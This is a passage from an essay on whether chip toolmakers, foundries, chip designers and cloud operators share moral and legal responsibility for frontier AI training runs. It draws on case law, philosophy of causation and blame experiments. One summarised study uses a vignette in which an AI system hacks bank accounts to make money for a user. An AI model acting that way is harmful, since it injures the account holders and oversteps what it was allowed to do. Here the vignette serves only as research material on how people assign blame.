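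Further down the chain, some substitutes are already in volume production, and the delay in switching to them comes mainly from limited capacity and the need to redesign chips. Samsung began using EUV commercially in 2019, the same year as TSMC, and in 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. Intel began volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in 2025, mostly for its own processors. An accelerator designer can't reuse a TSMC design at either company, because each foundry has its own design rules, and adapting a complex chip can easily take more than a year. Samsung and Intel also buy their EUV machines from ASML, so even if they took over work from TSMC, ASML would be no easier to replace.

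SMIC is much further from being a substitute for TSMC. It had $8 billion in revenue in 2024, against TSMC's $122 billion in 2025, and it can't buy EUV machines.

Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is at an earlier stage than Samsung's or Intel's chipmaking. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its coming accelerators would use its own HBM. According to press reports that year, CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, which SK Hynix had been selling since 2022. Yield is hard to predict from such plans, and a lab outside China would benefit only if it could buy the product.

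Nvidia's rivals are well past the prototype stage. Google trains its own models on its TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. OpenAI agreed the same month to buy enough AMD accelerators to draw six gigawatts of power. Nvidia's expected delay is therefore probably closer to a year or two than to ten. Its length depends heavily on how quickly TSMC, which also makes chips for Google and AMD, could fill the extra orders.

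### Whether restrictions speed up rivals

ASML argues that cutting off Chinese customers creates competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act, a US bill to block more sales to China, would speed up China's development of rival technology. Zhang (2026) reported his comments in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has an obvious reason to say this, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, but it may still be right.

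A ban on ASML's sales to China could plausibly speed up the development of substitutes by giving Chinese toolmakers customers. While Chinese chipmakers can buy ASML's machines, they have little reason to put up with worse domestic ones, and domestic toolmakers can't improve without real factories to test in. After Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, it turned to supporting Chinese equipment companies, one of which is now connected to the country's lithography effort.

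The best test so far is CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from about November 2024. China had decided to replace foreign equipment long before the modern controls began in 2018. Its 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. CSIS also found that research spending at eight large Chinese equipment companies grew very fast before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls were the main cause of progress, one would expect that growth to speed up.

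Fear of US controls led the memory maker YMTC to begin removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. The effort occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. The later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise, though. CSIS concludes that the controls clearly increased China's desire for its own equipment, but that doesn't show they sped up the equipment's development.

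This evidence has limits. China's greatest successes came in industries without controls, such as solar cells and electric cars, but those products are much simpler than lithography machines. The spending figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be doing some of the most important work. Selling can also help rivals, because Chinese engineers can take ASML's DUV machines apart to learn from them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* criticizes toolmakers for continuing to supply China with highly capable equipment. The committee favors tighter controls, so its conclusion is no more disinterested than ASML's.

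If ASML is even partly right, we have to calculate the expected delay from the odds that would hold after a refusal. Suppose refusing raised the chance of a substitute within three years from 25 to 50 percent, and left a 40 percent chance of one after six years and a 10 percent chance of none within ten. The expected delay would fall from 6.25 to 4.9 years. Refusing would still gain nearly five years, but the world might then have two suppliers instead of one. The Chinese evidence may not apply to a refusal aimed at TSMC, because China's government had already decided to replace imports and had a great deal of money to spend on it.

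A supplier's own actions therefore partly determine how essential it is. ASML bought its light-source maker, Cymer, in 2013, and it forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. AI Futures Project gives the example of Carl Zeiss, whose EUV optics business works only for ASML, which partly owns it. After decades of expensive development, ASML has ordinary commercial reasons for such arrangements. But they also lengthen the wait for a substitute, so ASML's position differs from that of the memory company that became irreplaceable only because its rival's factory burned down.

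## Measuring a supplier's distance from the decision to train

ASML is far removed from any lab's decision to train, no matter how long it goes without a rival. How much this reduces its responsibility depends partly on how we measure distance, and the obvious measures give different results.

### Steps, links and choices

The easiest way to measure a supplier's distance is to count the companies that come after it in the supply chain, but the count depends on how the work is divided among companies. On the route to OpenAI, four companies come after ASML: TSMC, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI itself. Google designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models, so only TSMC and Google come after ASML on that route, even though the same EUV machine could print chips for both routes. If Nvidia bought a cloud company, ASML would move a step closer to the labs that use that cloud,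 even if everyone kept using the machines in the same way.

Another measure is the strength of the links. For each link, estimate the chance that the next step happens, given that the earlier ones have, and multiply:

strength = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Four links at 0.9 transmit 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Two links at 0.5 transmit only 0.25, so a chain with half as many links can be much weaker.

| Supplier | Companies still to act before OpenAI trains | Companies still to act before Google trains | Strength of the chain to OpenAI if every link is 0.9 |
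|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 4 | 2 | 0.66 |
| TSMC | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Nvidia | 2 | not on this route | 0.81 |
| Microsoft | 1 | not on this route | 0.90 |

Real links vary widely in strength. A lab that rents a data center full of accelerators will almost certainly use them, but most advanced processors go into products other than AI chips, so the link from TSMC's factory to an AI chip is weak for any one wafer. An ASML EUV machine, however, prints wafers for years. Suppose it prints 1,000 batches, each with an independent 1 percent chance of ending up in a frontier training run. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. ASML therefore looks hardly remote over the machine's working life, even though it looks remote when one follows a single wafer.

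Link strength, like centrality, doesn't show what would happen if the supplier refused. If a training run has a 66 percent chance of happening with the sale and a 60 percent chance without it, the sale adds only six percentage points, however strong the chain. Courts also consider this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, defendants in the English-speaking legal tradition aren't liable for a harm if their act didn't make it more likely.

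One can also measure distance by counting the free choices that other people still have to make. This differs from counting steps, because some steps involve no new decision. Once Microsoft has signed a contract for computing time, delivering that time mostly means fulfilling the contract. Counting choices also differs from measuring link strength, because a free choice can be highly predictable. A lab that has just spent billions on accelerators will almost certainly train on them, but it still has to decide to. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about whether such a choice adds any distance between the supplier and the training run, beyond what the small chance of the lab changing its mind adds.

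Catholic moral theologians have long distinguished formal cooperation, where the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, from material cooperation, where the helper only provides something useful. Material cooperation can be permissible if there is a good enough reason for it. The reason must be stronger the closer the help is to the wrong, and also if the wrongdoer couldn't manage without it. A cloud operator would need a serious reason because its help is close, and ASML would need one because its help is indispensable. Like Lepora and Goodin, the theologians don't say how to weigh these two factors against each other, but under their scheme a supplier can't excuse itself by remoteness alone.

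### Whether the lab's free choice breaks the chain

A supplier might argue that its distance hardly needs measuring, because the lab's decision to train completely breaks the causal connection. The best-known version of this idea comes from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They write that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting in concert. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act).

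In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. It reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, so a person who supplies the means does not cause the decision (du Bois-Pedain 2021, *Novus Actus and Beyond*).

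A lab fits this principle better than the man in the case did. Du Bois-Pedain notes that philosophers treat an addict reaching for a drug as a standard example of unfree action. A company that plans a training run for months and employs lawyers to check the contracts is clearly acting freely. If the Lords were right about Kennedy, Nvidia and ASML do not seem to cause any training runs.

I think the comparison is weaker than that, though. The man who took the heroin risked his own life, and much of the appeal of letting Kennedy off comes from respect for that choice. A training run endangers people who did not choose the risk. Hart and Honoré's rule does extend to harm done to third parties, but respect for the victim's choice cannot support it in those cases. Their exception for people acting in concert might also apply to a cloud operator that builds a system to one lab's specifications.

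Courts also disagree about the drug cases themselves. Jones (2006), in *Causation, homicide and the supply of drugs*, questioned the English approach shortly before the House of Lords confirmed it, and noted that Scottish courts and several American ones had refused to treat the user's act as breaking the chain of causation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervening person breaks the causal chain only if they act with great culpability, usually by intending the harm or at least being reckless about it, and carelessness isn't enough. So if a lab trains because it has carelessly but sincerely underestimated the danger, its choice wouldn't shield its suppliers. They would be better shielded if the lab warned the public about catastrophe and trained anyway. The person must also act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied, so a supplier that pays a lab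 to train has a weaker defense.

### Feinberg on expectable choices

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré were wrong to start by assuming that an act must belong either to the person who does it or to someone who influenced it, because it can belong to both. Du Bois-Pedain uses his criticism to build an alternative test for the courts.

The test depends partly on how hard the first person had to push the second to act. If the slightest nudge was enough, the act mostly reflects the second person's character. If it took an overwhelming push, the act belongs to the first person as well. The test also depends on how expectable the act was. For Feinberg, the more expectable a human act is, voluntary or not, the less it cuts the connection to what came before. An act can be expectable because people generally behave that way, or because the first person knew something particular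 about the second.

An English case, *Wallace*, shows why du Bois-Pedain prefers this. A woman threw acid over a former lover, who was left terribly injured and in constant pain. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal, and received it. His request was free, deliberate and informed, yet it seems strange to conclude that the attack didn't cause his death. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to a jury, which convicted the attacker only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the attack was still connected to the death, since it had ruined the man's life and so made him want to die.

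The two parts of Feinberg's test give opposing results for a chip bought to train models. Training is about as expectable as a human act can be, because it is the reason for the purchase, but the seller does little to persuade the lab, which wanted to train before it asked for a price. Du Bois-Pedain adds that the ease of persuading someone is no excuse for knowingly exploiting their inclinations, which might apply to a company that advertises its accelerators by the size of the model they can train. Since the test is a matter of degree, the reasonable conclusion is that the lab's choice weakens the seller's connection to the training run but does not remove it.

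The courts also have a maxim that no intended harm is too remote. Du Bois-Pedain defends it by arguing that people who aim at a forbidden result already have sufficient reason not to act, however unlikely they are to succeed. The maxim probably doesn't apply to suppliers, because they don't aim at catastrophe. They may well want the training run, which sells more chips, but that is different from wanting the danger that comes with it.

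### Zimmerman and Kaiserman on intervening agents

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that there is "nothing special about intervening agents". He suggests that they seem to matter because we often can't foresee or control what other people will do. If that is the whole explanation, an assessor can ignore how many choices separate a supplier from a training run and consider only how predictable those choices are. A lab that is 95 percent likely to train would then put no more distance between the supplier and the run than a machine that is 95 percent likely to start by itself. The supplier of a chip bought for training would therefore be at almost no distance from the run.

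Alex Kaiserman, another philosopher, agrees that intervening agents have no special power to reduce responsibility, but he explains differently why they seem to. Suppose someone plants a bomb outside an enemy's house and lights the fuse, which goes out. In one version, a second enemy happens to walk past and relights it. In another, lightning does. The bomber seems less responsible in both versions than if the fuse had burned down normally, so the involvement of another guilty person can't explain the difference. Kaiserman argues that foresight can't explain it either, because the bomber could foresee the death equally well in every version. The difference is that when the fuse went out, lighting it had not been enough, in the circumstances, to kill anyone.

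Much therefore depends on what counts as part of "the circumstances". Kaiserman argues that we treat normal things as background, where "normal" can mean typical, working as designed, or permitted by the relevant norms. If a passenger jumps from a recklessly driven car in fear of death and breaks a leg, we hold the driver fully responsible, because jumping was a proper thing to do and the passenger had no reasonable alternative.

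Labs typically train on the accelerators they buy for training, and the chips work as designed when used this way. But anyone who thinks frontier training is wrong must also think it isn't proper, and the lab could have chosen not to train. So on Kaiserman's account the seller contributes to the risk without being its full cause. Oddly for critics of the suppliers, the premise that makes training wrong also weakens the suppliers' connection to it.

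A supplier may be less responsible for a training run if someone else freely chooses to start it, even when that choice was predictable. Compare a company that sells chips to a lab that is 95 percent likely to train with one that installs a timer that is 95 percent likely to start the same run without anyone deciding to. The company with the timer seems more responsible to me. One reason is that the lab's managers could still stop, and it is their job to consider it. Another is that sellers who were fully responsible for everything their customers predictably did would have to police them all. Zimmerman could reply that the remaining 5 percent already includes the chance of the managers stopping, and that the difficulty of policing customers is a practical reason to treat sellers leniently but doesn't show that they are less responsible. I suspect the buyer's free choice does reduce the seller's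 responsibility, but it is hard to see how it could reduce it much when the buyer has told the seller what the chips are for.

### Complicity without causation

Even if Hart and Honoré are right and the lab alone causes the risk, its suppliers may still be responsible as accomplices. Glanville Williams, a leading English criminal lawyer who shared Hart and Honoré's view, wrote that only the last person to choose freely is responsible for the result, "along with his accomplices". On this view, someone who lends a burglar a ladder doesn't cause the burglary but is a party to it. The law of complicity exists partly to cover people who didn't legally cause the crime, but only if they helped in certain ways, such as aiding or encouraging it.

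Du Bois-Pedain doubts that there is a gap to bridge, because help can causally influence a crime, in a looser sense of causation, while the criminal still acts freely. Which of them is right makes little difference to suppliers. A chip company accused of causing the risk may have a good reply in saying that the lab chose freely, but this doesn't answer an accusation of complicity, because being complicit means helping with a wrong that someone else chose to do. If a supplier had forced a lab to train, we would call the supplier the main wrongdoer rather than an accomplice.

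In Lepora and Goodin's moral account, too, no later choice automatically ends an accomplice's responsibility. The drawback of relying on complicity is that the case against a supplier then depends heavily on what it knew.

### How people judge causal chains

Psychologists have tested whether distance changes people's moral judgments. Engelmann and Waldmann (2021), in *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, ran three experiments with 1,302 people, varying how many links lay between an action and its outcome and how strong the links were. Participants judged more leniently when the chain was longer or its links were weaker, mainly because they thought the person who acted was less able to foresee the outcome. Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, explains that people assume this because a chain can seem weaker than a direct connection.

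Distance had a small effect once Engelmann and Waldmann controlled for factors that earlier studies had mixed up with it. Whether the person knew the causal links existed mattered much more. This favors measuring distance by the strength of the links rather than the number of steps, and it suggests that people would blame ASML less mainly to the extent that they thought it couldn't tell where its machines' output was going.

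A longer chain can even count against someone. Frenga, Schweitzera and McCrea (2024) reasoned in *Reversal of Fortune* that extra steps can look like extra chances to intervene that a negligent person failed to take. ASML has such chances because it services its machines for years after selling them.

Other experiments compare people at different points in the same chain. In a study by Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, 90 people read about Adam, who told Ben to attack a woman, and Ben, who attacked her, after which she died. Participants divided the blame between the two men in one exercise and rated each man freely in another. With the two exercises weighted equally, Ben's share of the blame was 54 percent and Adam's was 46 percent. The free ratings are better evidence of whether Ben's choice excused Adam. Cheung, Qiao and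 Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, reported average blame ratings of 91 for Ben and 83 for Adam on a scale from 0 to 100.

In a second study, with 256 people, some stories included another cause between the attack and the harm. In one, the woman survived with a damaged leg and later died when the injury made her fall downstairs. When there was an added cause, participants rated both men as slightly less of a cause and slightly less deserving of punishment, but didn't blame them significantly less. In another study, with 384 people, the stories also stated what each man had intended. There, the added cause had no significant effect on ratings of cause, blame or punishment, and intentions mattered more.

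That last study contains the result closest to the puzzle about ASML. Participants thought the woman had a 15 percent chance of still being harmed without Adam and a 23 percent chance without Ben. They considered it fairly likely (69 percent) that Adam would have found someone else if Ben had refused. So they saw Adam as less replaceable than Ben, but still blamed Ben more. Those who thought the harm would have happened without Adam blamed him less, so replaceability did affect blame, but it didn't outweigh carrying out the attack.

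By contrast, *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) found, in four experiments with 1,777 people, that when harmful behavior spread by copying, participants traced the harm back to whoever had started the chain, as far as the second degree of separation. They blamed the starter more when the behavior had branched out and done more damage. *The responsibility of setting a bad example* (2024), an earlier set of five studies with 945 people, also found that people blame a person whose harmful behavior others imitate.

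The chain that leads to a training run could start with ASML, which comes first in the flow of goods, or with the lab, whose demand for computing power leads a cloud operator to order accelerators and Nvidia to order wafers. Even if it starts with ASML, four companies come after ASML, which is further than the two degrees in the imitation experiments.

### Chains that include an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five studies of causal chains that include an AI system. In the basic story, a person asks an AI to make money and the AI hacks bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the person and the AI from 0 to 100.

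| Who chose what | Person as cause | AI as cause | Blame for person | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the top row, the more distant party gets more of the blame, the reverse of what happened with Adam and Ben. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference. Ben could have refused, whereas people see an AI that follows detailed instructions as more like a tool. When they swapped the roles and had an AI tell a person to hack the accounts, participants judged the person more of a cause than the AI.

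Another of their studies is more relevant to suppliers because it included the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, despite its distance from the hacking. When the developer had ignored its tests, its causal rating didn't differ significantly from the malicious user's, and participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome. However, they blamed the user more than the developer.

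Comparing a chip company to a developer that ignores its own test results is somewhat unfair, because the chip company sells a general-purpose product and may have broken no rule. Still, the result suggests that a supplier's distance from the decision to train won't reduce public blame much if the supplier ignored a warning.

### Why the results differ, and what they can show

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments tested different things. Engelmann and Waldmann compared the same kind of act in longer and shorter chains. Cheung and colleagues compared an instigator with the person who carried out the attack, and the imitation experiments concerned someone who prompted others to act without instructing them. The experiments also differed in how free the later agent was (a hired attacker could have refused, while an AI did as it was told), in what people knew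 and intended, and in whether they broke a norm. None of the experiments featured a company that lawfully sells an input to an informed customer and then leaves the decision to that customer, so any conclusion about Nvidia or TSMC is an extrapolation.

What people think is evidence on some points. Hart and Honoré presented their principles as those of ordinary common sense, so the principles lose some support if ordinary people don't reason that way. The case of Adam and Ben isn't a good test, because they acted in concert and the rule makes an exception for that. Imitators do act on their own, and participants still blamed the person being imitated. That isn't decisive, because people can blame someone for setting a bad example without thinking that person caused what others freely did. Such studies also help predict how a jury or the public would react to a supplier, which a company's lawyers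 might want to know.

Blame ratings can't show who is responsible. Participants blamed Ben more than Adam, though they thought Adam was harder to do without. They may have noticed that nearness matters more than being necessary, or the violence of the attack may have held their attention, and the ratings would look the same either way. One way to make progress is to ask whether people would stand by a judgment after learning what produced it. Most would probably stand by leniency toward someone who couldn't have foreseen the harm, but few would want to defend leniency toward a company merely because its factory is far from the data center and dull to hear about.

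## Establishing what a supplier knows about end use

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* found that people judge remote actors more leniently. Some suppliers far from the lab can foresee a good deal about end use, so they may not deserve that leniency. An assessor has to find out what each supplier knows.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* separates knowledge of the contribution from knowledge of its wrongness. A chip company that knows exactly which lab will train on its accelerators, but sincerely believes that the training is harmless, would have only the first kind of knowledge. Annual reports and contracts mostly provide evidence about the contribution.

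### What sellers at each layer see

| Seller | What it normally sees | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | The factory and its manufacturing process | Which chips a machine will print over its life |
| Foundry | The chip design and the number of wafers | Who will use the finished chips |
| Memory maker | The accelerator its memory will join | Which data center will buy that accelerator |
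| Chip designer | The buyer, and often the size of the cluster | What the buyer will run, or where resold chips go |
| Cloud operator | The account, the number of chips and how long they run | The customer's data and code |

ASML sells to a known factory, sends engineers to keep the machine running, and plans its products around its customers' future chips. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 names generative AI as a key source of demand for GPUs and HBM, and says that countries seeking independence in AI want to train their own models, which takes more leading-edge chips. ASML also led an investment round in Mistral AI, a French company that trains its own models, and holds about 11 percent of it. So ASML knows what its machines are helping to build, but not which wafers will become accelerators. About 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, some with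 new owners, so it also can't know what a machine will be doing decades from now.

TSMC sees more of the product. It reports that it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and it gives those customers the technical files they need to design chips for its factories. Yet TSMC warned in its 2024 annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and for what. Taipei Times (2025) pointed out that the warning came months after news that some of TSMC's AI chips had reached Huawei through intermediaries.

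TSMC knows much more about overall demand for its chips than about individual users, since a chip's layout doesn't reveal who will own it. After TSMC released its 2025 results, Manufacturing Dive reported that cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI accelerators along with other processors, brought in 58 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

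A memory maker sells HBM for a particular accelerator, and the accelerator's designer tests the memory before approving it. The memory maker may never learn which data center buys the finished product, but it almost certainly knows what the product is for.

Nvidia knows many of its final customers. It lists AI model makers among both its direct and indirect customers, and one direct customer provided 22 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026. Some direct customers are distributors and server makers, so the buyer may not be the user, and smugglers hide who the user is. But Nvidia must know roughly who wants its chips. At its March 2026 conference, Nvidia (2026) claimed to see at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027, from model builders and hyperscalers among others. Two months later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Nvidia's quarterly results (2026) that its platform "powers every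 frontier and open source model". This is probably an exaggeration, because Google trains on its own chips, but having said it, Nvidia can't claim to be unaware that its customers train frontier models.

Cloud operators usually know more about end use than any other supplier. An operator that builds a system to order, as Microsoft did for OpenAI, or agrees to supply up to a million accelerators, as Google did for Anthropic, knows who the customer is and broadly what it wants to do. But cloud contracts commonly restrict an operator's right to look at customers' data, so an operator may know that a training run is under way without knowing what the model can do.

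Some of the gaps in the table exist because companies keep information from each other. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2025 discussions of the chip industry's problems among experts from universities, industry and government. It concludes that secrecy in the supply chain makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for harm to workers and the environment. The paper isn't about catastrophic risk, but the same secrecy would hide a training run from the companies upstream.

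### One order and the whole business

A supplier can know that some of its customers train frontier models without knowing that a particular order will serve a particular run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of its output goes to AI, 40 percent of that to training, and half of that to frontier labs. The chance that any one order serves frontier training is then

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

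or 6 percent. The supplier can look at each order and correctly say that it probably has nothing to do with frontier training. But if the supplier fills fifty such orders, and they are independent, the chance that at least one serves frontier training is

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 0.95

A supplier can be unsure how any one order will be used and still be nearly certain about how its orders are used overall. This resembles the preface paradox in philosophy, in which an author believes every statement in a book but is also sure that the book contains a mistake somewhere.

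This result assumes that the uses of different orders are independent. If ten customers place five orders each, and each customer uses all five for the same purpose, the chance that at least one order serves frontier training is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46 percent. The expected number of such orders is still three, so the supplier contributes as much on average but is less certain to contribute at all. A supplier that has measured its own sales and found that 6 percent of last year's output went to frontier training doesn't need this calculation, because it already knows that it contributed.

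A supplier's knowledge of end use also limits what it can do. If it has only general knowledge, it can leave the business or attach a condition to every sale, but it has to know something about individual orders to refuse one and fill another.

### Products made only for AI

A supplier's knowledge of end use depends more on how specialized its product is than on its distance from the lab. The table shows this using Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of the share going to AI, and keeps the invented 40 and 50 percent for the later steps.

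| Product | Share going to AI | Chance that one order serves frontier training | Orders needed for a 95% chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | 18% | 16 |
| The invented example | 30% | 6% | 49 |
| Advanced processors | 12% | 2.4% | 124 |

A company making HBM learns far more about end use from an average order than a foundry learns from an average batch of processors, though neither deals with the AI lab. How much TSMC can infer depends on the work it is doing. Its ordinary wafers could end up in phones or laptops, but when it joins a large processor to stacks of HBM, it is almost certainly making an AI accelerator.

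The maker of a general-purpose product can still know something about its end use if the product lasts long enough. When ASML ships an EUV machine, it can be confident that the machine will contribute to some frontier training run over the years, without knowing which one.

If people are lenient toward distant companies because those companies are less able to foresee how their products will be used, memory makers deserve little leniency. A general electricity supplier may deserve more, even though it is closer to the lab, unless it has built a power line to a single AI data center.

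### Choosing not to know

Lepora and Goodin judge accomplices by what they should have known, so ignorance alone doesn't clear a supplier. The law has a similar rule against willful blindness, which means suspecting something and avoiding confirmation.

The leading American case on willful blindness, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), involved a supplier. The Hong Kong company Pentalpha copied a competitor's deep fryer and sold its version to American companies, which resold it. Before selling the fryer, Pentalpha asked a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that it had copied the design. The lawyer missed the competitor's patent and found no problem. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that Pentalpha had knowingly led its customers to infringe that patent. The Court explained that a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid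 learning it.

American law is less uniform than this suggests. Simons (2022) notes that neither the appeals court decision in *United States v. Heredia* nor the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, requires proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. A foundry that never asks what its chips are for, because nobody in the industry does, has taken no deliberate step to avoid the truth. It therefore isn't willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, but it may still count as knowing under the Code.

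Both tests require a high probability, and 6 percent is too low, so willful blindness can't make a supplier's ignorance about a typical order count as knowledge. The concept is hardly needed for the business as a whole, because a supplier that is 95 percent sure already knows enough.

Courts usually justify the rule by claiming that deliberately avoiding knowledge is as bad as having it. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch calls this the equal culpability thesis in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). His earlier paper *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) argues that the thesis is too broad, because the willfully ignorant are as culpable as those who know only if their failure to make reasonable inquiries was itself seriously wrong. Others think equal culpability depends on whether their motives are equally bad. On either view, a chip company that doesn't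 ask because it fears losing a sale would be more culpable than one that doesn't ask because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

It also matters what the supplier would have done if it had known. A supplier may say that asking would have been pointless because it would have filled the order anyway. If so, its ignorance made no difference to the sale and is a poor excuse for it.

In a large company, the sales staff may know the buyer while the engineers know the size of the cluster, so no single employee knows what the order is for. In 1987 an American appeals court treated a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Not all courts accept this approach, but without something like it, a company could stay ignorant by keeping its departments from sharing information.

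### What asking would cost

Ignorance is a good excuse for a supplier that had no reason to suspect anything, or that asked and got a convincing lie. In cases between these and willful blindness, the supplier's responsibility depends largely on how hard it would have been to find out the end use.

A supplier can learn in general terms what its products are used for with little effort. Epoch AI estimated from the outside how much of the world's HBM and advanced chip production goes to AI, and ASML, which already discusses future products with TSMC, could ask TSMC for a better figure. Tracing every wafer would take far more work and probably wouldn't change any decision ASML has to make. TSMC wouldn't need to question all 534 of its customers either, since it could start with the few whose chips it packages with HBM.

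Specific knowledge is harder to get. A lab may not want to tell Nvidia about its next model when Nvidia also supplies its competitors, and a supplier that asks too many questions could lose business to one that asks none. The answers also go out of date, because a lab can buy accelerators to run finished models and later use them to train new ones. A supplier can reduce these problems by asking only what it needs to know, such as whether the buyer plans a training run above a certain size, and by requiring the buyer to report any change of plan. The duty to ask is probably strongest for very large orders, where more is at stake and the effort of asking is small relative to the size of the order.

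Suppliers already have departments that could ask customers about end use. In its annual report, ASML (2025) lists potential misuse of technology among its material impacts on society, which means that it rated the issue as having medium or high importance. It assigned the equivalent of four full-time employees, out of more than 44,000, to environmental and human rights due diligence. ASML mentions labor but not AI in the stated priorities of its human rights program. The report shows that ASML accepts some responsibility for how people use its technology, but not that it has considered whether frontier training could cause a catastrophe.

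Asking customers about their plans won't show a supplier whether those plans are wrong. Suppliers have had good reason to look into the danger since 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. A supplier that examined the arguments carefully and found them unconvincing may be mistaken, but it is less to blame than one that didn't look because orders were good.

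### Whether only specific knowledge counts

Some would say that a seller is complicit only if it knows about a particular wrong. A shop that sells thousands of kitchen knives can be nearly certain that someone will use one in a crime, yet nobody calls the shopkeeper an accomplice. The same is true of car makers, banks and phone companies. If general knowledge were enough, almost every large business would be complicit in something, and the accusation would mean little. The US Supreme Court showed some sympathy for this view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorists' use of social media.

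The knife example shows that near certainty of some misuse isn't enough to make a seller responsible. But very few knives are used in crimes, and the shop doesn't depend on criminals for its income. Nvidia, by contrast, designs and advertises its accelerators partly for training models. If a third of the shop's knives went to assassins, and the shopkeeper had improved the blades for them, his ignorance of which customer would stab whom would be a weak defense.

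Requiring specific knowledge would also reward suppliers for not learning who their buyers are. A chip company could avoid complicity by selling through a distributor and asking it not to name the labs, even though the same labs would train the same models on the same chips.

The stricter view is more convincing about single orders. General knowledge is enough to judge a company's sales policy, but blaming the company for one sale requires that it knew, or should have found out, something about that sale. A foundry that makes a batch of processors with a 2.4 percent chance of being used for frontier training isn't knowingly helping with any particular run, while a cloud operator that reserves a building full of accelerators for a lab's next model is knowingly helping to train that model.

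## Testing the component-maker and neutral-carrier defenses

A cloud operator that knows what it is helping to train can still argue that companies in its position aren't responsible for what their customers do. Suppliers can draw two arguments of this kind from the law. One is that they only make a component, so whoever designs the finished product should be responsible for it. The other is that they serve everyone alike, as a telephone company does.

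Courts had good reasons for both rules, but some of those reasons are about who can most cheaply prevent an injury or pay for it. A supplier can use one of the rules in a moral argument only if the moral reason behind it also applies to selling computing power for training frontier models.

### Why courts protect component makers

In 1996 McArthur Davis, a worker at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis, reached into a press to remove a scrap of metal. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. The Komatsu press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something interrupts it. But another company had drawn up the line's layout, to the factory's specifications, with a robot in the path of the beam, so the factory could run the press only with the light curtain off.

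In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that state law protected component makers, answering a question from the federal appeals court hearing Davis's suit against Komatsu. The Tennessee court adopted section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a nonbinding summary of the law by a private body of lawyers. It found that every court to consider the doctrine protecting component makers had accepted it.

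Under section 5, a seller is liable if its component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. If the component is sound, the seller is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The official comments on section 5 call it "unjust and inefficient" to blame the seller of a sound part for somebody else's design. Sellers would have to hire experts in every customer's business to check products they had no role in developing. Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, treats fairness and efficiency as separate reasons, and would hold component makers liable for someone else's product only where both support it. It is efficient to put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the company that can find and fix the danger at the lowest cost. A car's designer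 is much better at finding flaws in the car than the maker of a sound bolt is. It is also fair to spare the bolt maker, because its connection to the flaw is so remote.

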